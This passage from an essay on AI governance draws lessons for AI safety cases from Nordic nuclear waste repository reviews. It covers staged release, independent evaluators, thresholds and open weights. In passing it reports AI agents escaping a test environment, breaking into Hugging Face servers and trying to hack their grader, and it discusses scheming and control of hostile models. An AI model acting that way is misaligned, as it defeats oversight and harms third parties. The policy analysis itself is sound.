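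Feakins, Habli and Morgan (March 2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI researchers have borrowed the name of the safety case but left out much of the method. In their view, most AI safety cases claim that a finished model is safe because testers found nothing wrong with it. An aircraft engineer would instead point to careful decisions throughout the design, with tests as one part of the argument. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", where a safety case rubber-stamps what a company has already decided. They also object to writing separate cases for different parts of a model's development, such as the first stage of training, because decisions at one stage affect the others.

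A safety case written just before release comes too late to change very much. The comparison with aircraft is less helpful than it seems, because engineers choose how each part of an engine will behave, whereas AI developers train a model and then find out much of what it does by testing it. Safety cases for AI will therefore have to rely more on testing than those for aircraft do. The Nordic programmes also offer a way to avoid the problem of separate cases, since SKB and Posiva wrote a new case for each major step but covered the whole repository every time.

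The AI literature seems to have overlooked these programmes. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works on what AI governance can learn from the nuclear field. They cover the early history of nuclear technology, international security, international institutions and domestic safety rules. The works on domestic rules look at nuclear power plants and at other industries such as aviation, medicines and finance, but apparently not at waste disposal. Kierans and colleagues also concentrate on reactors. The closest link to the Finnish and Swedish programmes is a 2004 NEA report on uncertainty in safety cases, which Feakins and colleagues cite.

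This is a pity, because a new AI model is more like a repository than a reactor in that its developer has to argue for the safety of something nobody has operated before.

### Rehearsing the review

SKI and SSI reviewed SR-Can three years before SKB applied for a licence, and STUK did a practice review of a draft of Posiva's construction application. Early reviews like these need a draft that resembles the final case, reviewers who will also review the final version, and enough time to act on their criticism.

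An AI developer could write a draft safety case before training a model, using its previous model and small experiments to predict what the new one will be able to do. Some of the predictions would be wrong, but reviewers could still learn from the draft. SR 97 gave its reviewers a good idea of how SKB reasoned and where its methods were weak, even though the repositories it described were hypothetical.

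The evaluators now working inside Anthropic could review such a draft, and there may sometimes be time for it. In autumn 2026 Anthropic decided that its next model needed better security and alignment (how reliably a model behaves as its developers intend), and it postponed pretraining, the first main stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. An outside team could read a draft safety case and list its gaps in six weeks, if the company had the draft ready.

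The drawback is that reviewers would have to judge a document they had helped to shape, as STUK did. People who work inside a company every day may find this even harder. A second team that has not seen the draft should therefore review the final case.

### Answering reviewers in public

SSM published its written questions to SKB together with the answers, so outsiders could see which criticisms SKB had dealt with. An AI developer could do the same with little effort. Its evaluators would number their criticisms, and the developer would answer each one before the next release.

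Some answers to criticism would have to stay secret, since a full account of how a model could help someone make a biological weapon might be dangerous. Anthropic already publishes a redacted version of its risk report. A developer could similarly publish the criticism, answer the evaluators confidentially and let them say publicly whether the answer satisfied them.

The rules for talking to evaluators also need to be public. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI development. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in August. In October OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

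OpenAI and the researchers disagree about why they were fired. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, gives both accounts. OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job, and that the company cited the way Korbak had done so as its reason, without giving details. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. In a joint letter, the researchers wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, and that they feared the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

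Outsiders cannot tell from this who is right. Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule while trying to make a model safer. A published protocol on what evaluators may ask and what staff may tell them would have made the dispute easier to judge. It would also help other employees, who may now hesitate to answer evaluators' questions, whatever OpenAI's reasons were.

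### Thresholds set in advance

SKB set numerical criteria for many of its safety functions, and the regulator set the overall limit on risk. AI developers already have thresholds for dangerous abilities. Feakins and colleagues compare Anthropic's AI Safety Levels and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels to safety levels in other engineering fields, but note that industry standards usually support the engineering levels.

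These thresholds determine when a model needs stronger safeguards, but a developer also needs to know whether the safeguards work well enough. Feakins and colleagues mention research by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI evaluation organisation, that reduced scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. That is a large improvement, but nobody can say whether it is sufficient until someone decides what rate is acceptable. At a rate of 1 per cent, a model would scheme in 10,000 of every million tasks, although a rate measured in special tests would probably not carry over directly to ordinary use.

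SKB could revise several of its own criteria, but not the risk limit, which the regulator set. An AI developer that sets every threshold itself can relax one when a promising model is about to fail it. The developer should probably propose the detailed indicators, because it knows its model best, but somebody else should set the final limit.

### Conditions for the next step

When STUK approved Posiva's construction licence, it specified work that Posiva had to complete before particular stages, such as digging the disposal tunnels. Such conditions require an authority that can withhold permission. American AI developers face no such authority, but they can set conditions for themselves.

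Anthropic has taken a small step in this direction. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. This is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) calls the offer inadequate because it is so short.

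A more basic weakness is that the waiting period ends after 14 days, whatever anyone has found out about the model. Posiva, in contrast, could move on only when it had produced the evidence, however long that took. Anthropic could improve its rule without new law by naming the tests a model must pass during the 14 days and extending the wait if the model fails or the results are unclear.

### Reviewers who can check for themselves

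The Nordic regulators collected fees from the nuclear industry but chose their own experts, who could rebuild SKB's calculations. The Swedish state also gave money to environmental groups that opposed the repository.

Independent review of AI is only partly in place. The UK AI Security Institute has government funding, but a non-profit that works at a company's invitation may lose its access if it is too critical. Kierans and colleagues complain that checking the safety of powerful models is largely left to the companies or to evaluators they hire to test the final product. Hatz describes a proposal for private auditors to examine a company's governance and security while a public body runs the most safety-critical model tests.

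Repeating a developer's work is also much harder in AI. Geier could simulate the fractures at Forsmark independently, but few organisations could afford to train a leading AI model again. Evaluators can still write their own tests and rerun the developer's. They should also check steps that everyone else takes for granted, as Geier did. For example, if a developer reports that a model misbehaved in 2 per cent of tests, an evaluator could read a sample of the other 98 per cent to look for misbehaviour the developer missed.

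Governments could easily copy the grants to outside critics. A government could charge developers a fee and let an independent body distribute the money to university groups and other organisations that want to challenge a safety case. Such critics now have to raise their own money and usually see only what the developer publishes.

### An illustration: one model, four releases

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has trained a model that can work on software for hours without supervision. The main worry is that it might do something seriously harmful that nobody asked for, such as breaking into another company's servers. Evaluators give it 10,000 test tasks, and it does nothing of that kind.

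The true rate could still be above zero. If an event never happens in a number of independent trials, statisticians can be 95 per cent confident that its true rate is below about 3 divided by the number of trials. Here that limit is 3 in 10,000, or 300 per million tasks.

The company first uses the model internally for 30 days, then gives selected customers access for 60 days, and then opens it to everyone. It monitors every task. If it never finds a serious harmful action, the evidence grows as follows:

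| Step | Tasks per day | Evidence before the step | Upper limit on the rate | Harmful actions per day at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | 20,000 | 10,000 tests | 300 per million | 6 |
| Limited access | 200,000 | 600,000 internal tasks | 5 per million | 1 |
| General access | 10 million | 12 million customer tasks | 0.25 per million | 2.5 |
| Open weights | Unknown | No relevant monitoring | Unknown | Unknown |

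If the company had gone straight from the tests to general access, the evidence would have been consistent with up to 3,000 harmful actions a day. The two steps in between take 90 days and lower that upper limit to two or three. Even that may be too many, depending on how much harm each action could do, so someone has to set the acceptable number before the results come in.

Each approval would list what the company must show next. Permission for internal use might require the company to isolate the model from the internet, because six harmful actions a day would be unacceptable on an open network. It might also bar any wider release after a single confirmed break-in until the evaluators had accepted the company's explanation of the cause. Before general access, the company would have to publish its reply to every point the evaluators had raised.

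The calculation generously assumes that the monitors catch every serious action, that the model stays the same, and that tasks at one step resemble those at the next. The last assumption is particularly weak for the step to general access, because selected customers are much less likely than the general public to include people who deliberately misuse the model. The evaluators would therefore have to try hard to misuse the model themselves before that step.

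Releasing a model's weights openly requires a different safety argument, because anyone with a copy can remove the safeguards, train the model further and run it without monitoring. The 12 million monitored tasks are weak evidence here, since all of them took place with the safeguards on. The evaluators would have to strip out the safeguards, train the model for harmful purposes and test whether it could then help to cause a catastrophe. Much like a repository developer at closure, the company would have to show that its system will remain safe when nobody controls it.

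### Months instead of decades

One objection is that AI development moves too fast for this kind of review. STUK and its experts spent more than 250 person-years on the Finnish repository, while AI companies release new models every few months.

STUK's full review of the construction application took only about 20 person-years of the total, which 80 people could do in three months. Eighty specialists are a lot to find, but not an unrealistic number for an industry as large as AI. Most of the remaining time went to preparation and supervision. AI evaluators could reuse much of what they learn about a company from one model to the next, and those who stay inside the company would not have to start again at each release.

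A bigger team cannot speed up everything. Users may take months to discover a new way to misuse a model, just as clay takes years to absorb water. Incomplete documents also slowed the Finnish review. A fixed deadline for an AI review would give the developer a reason to submit incomplete material late, so the review period should begin only when the evaluators agree that they have what they need.

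### Models that change, or recognise a test

A review is of limited use if the developer then releases something different. Developers often retrain a model after testing or give it new tools. STUK made Posiva account for even the smallest change to its plant.

That would be too slow for most AI updates. Buhl and colleagues suggest a more practical rule in their sample case. It allows for a year of expected gains after release from better prompting and supporting software, plus a limited amount of extra training. Once the model exceeds this allowance, the developer must write a new safety case. This seems a good solution for models that a company runs itself, but nobody can enforce it for models whose weights have been published.

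A model that behaves well only because it detects a test is harder to deal with, and copper canisters do not pose this problem. According to Amodei's September essay, the agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to hack into the system that was grading them. A model that can do this could make a safety test worthless, and more tests of the same kind would not help.

A partial answer may come from SKB's calculation that assumes every canister has a hole from the first day, whatever the cause. A developer could likewise assume that its model is hostile and ask how much harm it could do with the access it has. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute have sketched a safety case of this kind, which relies on controlling a model instead of trusting it. The approach works best when the model has few permissions. It is weaker than SKB's calculation because a hostile model could look for gaps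 in its restrictions. It also becomes less convincing as models grow more capable.

### The cost of waiting

Finland could extend STUK's deadline three times because the spent fuel was in safe storage and no competitor was racing to bury its own fuel first. AI companies do face that kind of competition. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the same problem in its title. Each company might prefer that all of them slow down, but loses if it is the only one to do so.

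Some companies have nevertheless paused training. OpenAI did so after the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic's six-week delay is more interesting because, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, no incident forced it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

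A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the pause was real, or whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later training stages anyway. Outsiders have no good way to answer this, but evaluators inside the company could. Amodei's September essay presents such evaluators as the main way to verify any promise to slow down.

The delay came at a sensible point. Sweden's Stipulation Act had required proof too late, when the reactors were almost finished. An AI company that discovers a problem just before release has already paid for the training and may have promised the model to customers. Before pretraining, the company has much less to lose, and its safety standards are easier to enforce.

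Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for internal AI research. Critics think delays of this size achieve too little. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tested the idea using a forecasting model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that forecast, a 60-day wait postponed superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by about four months, and Anthropic's 14-day wait postponed it by 37 days. The effect was small because researchers could keep using the previous model, which was only slightly worse.

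In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter, so Lifland wants an immediate pause in AI research and an attempt to negotiate an international agreement. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

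The disagreement is mainly about how long it would take to learn to make very capable AI safe. If a year or two would be enough, as Amodei hopes, reviews lasting a few months could provide a useful part of that time. If Lifland is right, no series of short reviews will be enough, and a regulator would have to be willing to refuse approval for years. STUK and SSM could take years over a decision without worrying that somebody else would go ahead in the meantime. An AI regulator could do so only if its rules covered all the serious competitors.

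### What nobody can take back

A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026), a commentator's newsletter, reports that the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June 2026. Withdrawal does not undo harm the model has already caused, but it prevents more. In this respect, the early steps of a staged release are easier to reverse than burying spent fuel.

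Publishing weights is at the other extreme, because nobody can recover every copy of a file that thousands of people have downloaded, whereas workers could probably recover canisters even from a closed repository. Publication should therefore require a developer's strongest safety case. The developer can also get much of the benefit of waiting by first keeping the model on its own computers for a year or two, while outsiders study it and others strengthen their defences against misuse.

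If someone steals the weights during internal use, the model goes straight to the last and least reversible step without anyone's approval. The first safety case, made before the company trains the model, should therefore include evidence that the weights are secure. Anthropic said that improving the security of its weights was one of the two main reasons for its delay.
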